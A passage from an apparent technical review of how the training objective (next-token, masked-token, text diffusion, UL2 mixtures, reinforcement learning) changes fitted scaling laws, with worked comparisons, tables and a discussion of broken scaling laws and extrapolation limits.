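Almost every run in the pools described above used next-token loss, so those pools can't show how the training objective affects a scaling law. Evidence of that effect comes from studies that train models on two or more objectives and fit a separate law to each.

### Four training objectives

In next-token prediction, the model assigns each token a probability based only on the text before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text, so the usual loss is the exact negative log-likelihood per token.

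Masked-token prediction hides a fixed share of the tokens, usually 15%, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. Only the hidden tokens count towards the loss.

Mixed denoising combines several tasks of this kind. In UL2, a mixture developed at Google, the model fills gaps that average 3 tokens, fills gaps that are much longer or cover up to half of the text, and continues a text from a random point.

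Text diffusion trains a model to repair text with varying amounts of damage. Masked diffusion draws a share r between 0 and 1 at random for each text and hides each token with probability r. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives the loss for a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, as

L = −(1/T)·(1/r)·Σ log p(x_t | the partly hidden text)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token and the sum covers only the hidden positions. Dividing by r compensates for the number of hidden tokens. With r = 0.1, for example, training hides about a tenth of the tokens and counts each one ten times. To write new text, the model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps, often many at a time. Uniform diffusion swaps tokens for random ones instead of hiding them, so the model must also work out which tokens are wrong.

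These losses are not directly comparable. Masked-token predictions are made with more context. For example, many words could follow "New", but the word missing between "New" and "City" is almost certainly "York". A diffusion loss is only an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood.

### Masked-token and next-token training on proteins

In *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted a separate scaling law to each of the two objectives. Each token is one of the 20 amino acids that form protein chains. They trained over 300 models with 3.5 million to 10.7 billion parameters on 5 to 200 billion tokens, and found the best model size at each of seven compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^21 operations.

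| Objective | Best N grows as | Best D grows as | Change in N for 10 times the compute | Change in D for 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | C^0.578 | C^0.422 | × 3.8 | × 2.6 |
| Masked-token | C^0.776 | C^0.230 | × 6.0 | × 1.7 |

The masked-token models are smaller at low compute budgets but catch up in size as the budget grows. The fitted constants imply a crossing at about 6 × 10^21 operations, while the paper gives about 10^22. Both figures are beyond the largest budget in the fit.

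At 10^21 operations, the fitted curves give a loss of about 2.2 for next-token training and 2.0 for masked-token training. The lower loss doesn't show that masked-token training is better, because masked-token predictions use context from both sides.

Researchers often get round this by comparing slopes instead of losses. *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation* (2026) does so for protein models with different vocabularies, whose losses also aren't on the same scale. But slopes depend on the scale too. If L = E + k·C^−γ, where E is the floor, the logarithm of L falls with a slope of about γ·(L − E)/L against the logarithm of C, so an objective with a lower floor looks steeper even when γ is the same. Cheng's exponents for loss against compute, 0.027 for next-token and 0.034 for masked-token training, come from a formula with no floor, so they are also affected by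 differences in the floor.

Training on one objective can also help with the other. Cheng's team trained models on next-token loss first and then on masked-token loss. Not counting the compute used in the first phase, their loss was lower than that of models trained on masked-token loss from scratch, by 0.025 at 85 million parameters and by 0.045 at 1.2 billion. In the opposite order, the benefit was 0.02 at 230 million parameters and almost nothing at 1.7 billion.

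The team expressed the benefit as a number of tokens. For a model with N parameters and D_m tokens of masked-token training, an earlier next-token phase is worth about

3.65 × 10^5 · D_m^0.137 · N^0.369

extra masked tokens. With 470 million parameters and 85 billion masked tokens, that is about 18 billion. The team had used 21 billion tokens in the first phase of such a model, so by this formula the phase didn't quite pay for itself. The model nevertheless did slightly better on two of three protein tasks than one that had spent the same compute on masked-token training alone, and equally well on the third.

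### Diffusion with plentiful data

*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) compared next-token training with three kinds of text diffusion at five compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 operations. All the models used the same data, tokenizer and input length. To match the next-token loss, masked diffusion needed about 14 times the compute, uniform diffusion 23 times, and Eso-LM, a hybrid designed for faster generation, 32 times. The losses fell at similar rates as compute increased, so over this range, changing the objective multiplies the compute needed by a roughly constant factor.

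The multiplier for masked diffusion was 16 when the team trained on the standard bound, the same as in an earlier study by Nie and colleagues. It fell to 14 when the team dropped the 1/r weighting during training but kept it for evaluation.

All these figures compare an upper bound with an exact likelihood, so they overstate the gap by an unknown amount. If the loss falls roughly as C^−0.05, a bound that is 1% too high makes the multiplier about 22% too large. The team also used one batch size and one learning-rate schedule throughout, which may suit some objectives better than others. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) re-examines the gap.

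Von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, tuned both settings. They trained diffusion models of 25 to 570 million parameters in 510 runs, with five kinds of noise ranging from pure masking to pure random replacement. The loss fell as C^−0.0496 for masked diffusion and C^−0.0522 for uniform diffusion. The laws also predicted the losses of models with 3 and 10 billion parameters, the larger of which used about 50 times the compute used in the fit.

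Uniform diffusion's loss was 3.2% higher than masked diffusion's at 10^18 operations but only 1.7% higher at 10^21. At that rate, the gap would close at roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, over 200 times the compute of the team's largest run.

Von Rütte's team also concluded that diffusion models need more parameters relative to tokens than next-token models do. They based this on exponents for the best model size from several studies, including one by Ni and colleagues. (They read Nie's values off a plot.)

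| Study | Next-token | Masked diffusion | Uniform diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.49 | | |
| Nie and colleagues | 0.644 | 0.634 | |
| Ni and colleagues | | 0.514 | |
| von Rütte and colleagues | | 0.566 | 0.589 |

Most of these comparisons are across studies, so they mix the effect of the objective with every other difference. Only Nie's team measured both objectives, and their two exponents are almost equal. The three estimates for masked diffusion differ by 0.12, which is more than the gap between von Rütte's masked diffusion and Hoffmann's next-token models. In Sahoo's matched runs, the best diffusion models had about half as many parameters as the best next-token models, which suggests the opposite effect. The evidence that diffusion changes the best split is therefore weak, whereas Cheng measured a large difference within a single study of protein models.

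The same caution applies to a figure in which von Rütte's 10-billion-parameter diffusion model falls on the trend for DeepSeek's next-token models. A footnote says the two sets of values aren't directly comparable, because the diffusion values mix the likelihood of whole texts with that of texts completed from a prompt.

### Diffusion with scarce data

The ranking can reverse when models train on repeated data. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), next-token models had the lower loss near the compute-optimal point but soon stopped improving and began to overfit. Masked diffusion models made better use of the repeated text and overtook them. The paper derives a formula for the compute at which this happens. Ni and colleagues, quoted in *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026), also found a crossover, which came later with more or better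 data and earlier with larger models.

A smaller experiment, *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), used the same data, model dimensions and number of steps for both objectives. Next-token training converged faster but overfitted sooner. The best length of training therefore differs between the objectives, and a comparison after a fixed number of steps can favour either one.

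A likely explanation is that diffusion hides a different part of the text on every pass, so each pass trains the model on a slightly different problem. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tests whether next-token training gains the same advantage when the input is corrupted in similar ways and the loss is unchanged. If it does, part of the apparent effect of the objective comes from how training presents the data.

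Masked-token training also hides different tokens on each pass, but Cheng's team saw the opposite result. They trained 3-billion-parameter protein models on 200 billion tokens drawn from a set of about 15 billion. Next-token training gave diminishing returns, while masked-token training overfitted severely under all three ways of repeating the data that they tried. They attribute the overfitting to the model seeing context on both sides of a hidden token, which makes memorising easier. Masked diffusion has that context too, but it varies the share of hidden tokens, and the diffusion studies used ordinary text instead of proteins. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences. A forecast for masked diffusion based on masked-token training, its closest relative, would have been badly wrong about repeated data.

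The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the scaling of text diffusion models as "far less understood" than that of next-token models. It calls for experiments that vary model size, noise, tokenizer and number of generation steps independently, because most existing comparisons cover only a single point.

### A short second phase on another objective

A developer can also change the objective late in training. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) continued training Google's PaLM models, which have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, on the UL2 mixture and called the results U-PaLM. For the largest model, the extra phase used 1.3 billion tokens from the original training data and added 0.16% to the compute.

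The team couldn't compare losses across the two objectives, so they compared average scores on 26 language tasks. They started the extra phase from seven checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter PaLM model and three of the 540-billion-parameter one. When started from the middle checkpoint of the larger model, U-PaLM scored about as well as a PaLM model trained with 2.35 times the compute.

The saving varied over the course of training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it was largest in the middle of training. For the largest model, the gain was still growing at the last checkpoint, after 780 billion tokens. The gain also varied by task. U-PaLM beat PaLM on 21 of the 26 tasks. On a separate set of harder tasks, it scored 67.0% on following directions, compared with PaLM's 55.3%, but only 86.5% on putting things in logical order, compared with PaLM's 92.3%.

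Some of the gain may not come from the objective. The extra phase let the model read the first part of each text in both directions, which PaLM could not do. The phase also used a low learning rate, and a low rate at the end of a run can reduce the loss by itself. Continuing PaLM on next-token loss for the same 1.3 billion tokens at the same learning rate would isolate the effect of the low rate.

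### Reinforcement learning and its ceiling

Reinforcement learning usually follows pre-training. The model writes answers, a checker scores them, and the optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is the share of correct answers, so it can't exceed 1.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve:

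R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R₀ is the reward at the start and R_max the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and s sets how steeply the curve rises. (The paper writes A for the ceiling and B for the steepness.) Well beyond C_mid, the formula simplifies to

R_max − R ≈ (R_max − R₀)·(C_mid/C)^s

so the distance from the ceiling shrinks as a power of compute, like the removable part of a loss. The curve differs from an ordinary scaling law mainly at the start, where it is nearly flat.

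The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems and measured its reward on 1,000 held-out problems. They fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, excluding the earliest part, and the curve closely predicted the reward up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. Across three repeats of a shorter run, the fitted reward ceiling varied by about 0.02.

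Different recipes had different ceilings. Calculating the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. But removing that change from the final recipe barely changed the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling, so the benefit depended on the rest of the recipe.

A recipe with a lower ceiling can lead early on. For example, suppose two recipes both start at 0.30 and have s = 1.5. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 0.60 and a C_mid of 3,000. The first is ahead after 1,000 GPU-hours, at 0.40 against 0.35, but by 10,000 the second has overtaken it, at 0.56 against 0.49. Khatri and colleagues found that larger batches and longer answers both slowed early progress but raised the ceiling.

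The ceiling is hard to estimate until the curve begins to flatten. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler formula in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount of reward. Both fitted the observed runs with an average R² above 0.99, although the simpler formula has no ceiling and eventually predicts a reward above 1. Extrapolation was reliable up to about twice the compute for maths and less so for coding and planning.

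These forecasts extrapolate much less far than the 50-fold forecast for diffusion losses. Each curve also follows one model on one set of problems, so it doesn't show how the ceiling depends on N or on the amount of pre-training. Khatri's team leave a law that includes those inputs to future work.

### Why a pool can't describe an unseen objective

The training objective is a categorical variable, like the choice between a transformer and Mamba, so a pooled law can't interpolate to a new objective as it can to a new N or D. Each objective other than the reference has a weight that affects only the runs using that objective. If the pool contains no such runs, every value of the weight fits equally well. Adding more next-token runs would improve the estimates of the shared constants but wouldn't help estimate that weight.

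A forecast therefore has to assume that the new objective resembles some of the old ones. Partial pooling can express this assumption, but with so few objectives the shared distribution is very uncertain. Sahoo's three diffusion methods had compute multipliers of 14, 23 and 32, with a geometric mean of about 22. If a fourth method came from the same lognormal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for its multiplier would run from about 3 to 170. This interval also assumes that the new method is another kind of diffusion with plentiful data.

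Describing objectives by quantities, such as the share of hidden tokens, would narrow the range if the constants changed smoothly with those quantities. Von Rütte's five kinds of noise allow a small test, because one number sets the balance between masking and random replacement. Averaging the size exponents for pure masking and pure replacement gives 0.578 for an even balance, but the measured value was 0.534, with an interval of about ±0.015. Even between these closely related objectives, the error is large enough to change the predicted best model size by about 35% over a thousandfold increase in compute. Interpolation worked for the loss exponent, which was close to halfway between its values for the two objectives.

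### Comparing objectives on benchmarks

Benchmark scores might be comparable when losses aren't. Sahoo's team trained four 1.7-billion-parameter models on the same 2.1 trillion tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school science questions (ARC-Easy), everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) and school maths problems (GSM8K). The team fine-tuned each model on similar problems before the maths test.

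| Objective | ARC-Easy | PIQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 72.7 | 78.1 | 62.9 |
| Masked diffusion | 50.5 | 62.2 | 58.8 |
| Uniform diffusion | 53.4 | 62.7 | 65.8 |
| Eso-LM | 46.0 | 55.6 | 33.4 |

Next-token training scores clearly higher on the first two tests and on the four others of the same kind that the team ran. In these tests, the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability. A diffusion model can only bound or estimate that probability, which may put it at a disadvantage. Scores on the maths test are easier to compare because every model writes out an answer. Uniform diffusion scores highest there, although its loss was worse than masked diffusion's. Its lead over next-token training is 38 of 1,319 questions, about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

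Speed complicates the comparison further. A diffusion model can generate text faster by filling in more tokens per step, but this usually lowers quality, so its performance is a curve of quality against speed. In Sahoo's tests, next-token models produced the best text but were the slowest, and uniform diffusion was best at most of the higher speeds. The team measured quality by the probability that Llama-2 assigned to the text. Llama-2 is itself a next-token model, and this measure may favour text that resembles Llama-2's own.

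A benchmark lets researchers compare trained models, but it doesn't predict how a new objective will scale. Predicting that requires extrapolating the scores, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* argues that no simple formula fits the scores on every task, because some tasks improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse. The paper proposes a network that uses a run's early scores to forecast its later ones, which could in principle work for a run on a new objective. But the network was trained on next-token runs, so it would first need testing on runs with other objectives.

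### Pilot runs with borrowed constants

A few small runs on the new objective provide evidence that the pooled runs lack. To keep costs down, a developer can fit only some of the constants to these runs and borrow the rest from next-token families, although borrowed constants fit T5-Pile poorly in Choshen and colleagues' tests.

The studies above show how borrowing an exponent from another training objective could lead to the wrong model size. Suppose a developer of masked-token protein models finds that the best size at 10^19 operations is about 34 million parameters, then uses the next-token exponent of 0.578 to plan a run at 10^21. That exponent gives about 490 million parameters, while Cheng's masked-token law gives 1.2 billion. Cheng's team report that a model can be 40% too small or 80% too large and stay within 0.01 of the lowest loss, but this one would be 60% too small.

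With Nie's exponents for masked diffusion and next-token training, 0.634 and 0.644, the same procedure would be off by only about 5%. Borrowing therefore works for one pair of objectives but not another, and the developer can't tell which case applies without measuring the exponent, which takes pilot runs at several compute budgets.

Loss-to-loss prediction needs fewer runs, but its supporters tested it on changes of data, always with next-token loss. A similar curve might relate the losses under two different objectives, and matched pairs of runs such as Sahoo's and Cheng's could be used to look for one.

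Pilot runs must resemble the large run in more than their objective. Short runs on fresh text favour next-token training over diffusion, so they would point to the wrong objective for a large run that repeats scarce text many times. In reinforcement learning, a pilot that stops before the curve flattens leaves the performance ceiling unknown. In these cases, a range of forecasts is more useful than a single curve. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most extrapolation methods give only a single best estimate, and develops a Bayesian method that gives a range. That range still depends on the curves assumed plausible beforehand, so using the method for a new objective also assumes that the new curve will resemble them.

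### Breaks beyond the data

Even a precise fit to the pilot runs fails if the curve later changes slope. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that allows for such breaks. For a quantity x, such as the amount of compute or data, and a single break, it is

y = y_∞ + k·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/w))^(−c₁·w)

Here y is the loss or error and y_∞ is its limit. The break lies at x = d, and w is its width. When x is much smaller than d, the bracket is close to 1 and y − y_∞ falls as x^−c₀. When x is much larger than d, the bracket is close to (x/d)^(1/w), and y − y_∞ falls as x^−(c₀ + c₁). Each further break multiplies the formula by another bracket with three constants of its own. If c₁ is negative and large enough in magnitude, the curve can turn upwards.

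This formula extrapolated most accurately of the five compared on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks. It also fitted results from reinforcement learning in games and from diffusion models of images, so one form can describe many objectives. Its constants must still be fitted to runs on each objective.

Caballero and colleagues used the formula to study the limits of prediction. They trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, using 144 to 1,008 training examples. As the number of examples grew, the error fell slowly at first, then much faster after a sharp break at about 415. To predict the rest of the curve, they needed results from runs with at least 720 examples, well past the break. They then repeated this with noise-free data generated from the fitted formula, which is like averaging over infinitely many runs. They still needed points up to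 415.

To see why, suppose c₁ = 1 in the formula. At half the distance to a gradual break with w = 1, the bracket already lowers y − y_∞ by 33%, so a fit can detect the break in advance. At half the distance to a sharp break with w = 0.1, the bracket lowers it by only 0.01%, far less than the usual variation between random seeds. At a tenth of the distance to the sharp break, the effect is about one part in 100 billion. Two laws with sharp breaks in different places, or with no break at all, therefore fit the pilot runs equally well but give very different forecasts.

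Caballero's team conclude that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data. This applies to next-token training too, but developers have already scaled that objective over many orders of magnitude, and its loss has mostly followed a smooth curve. A new objective has no such record. The next-token record makes a sharp break in the new loss seem unlikely only if the two losses scale similarly, and small runs can't show whether they do. That takes runs close to the scale of the forecast, and each run can rule out breaks only up to about its own size.
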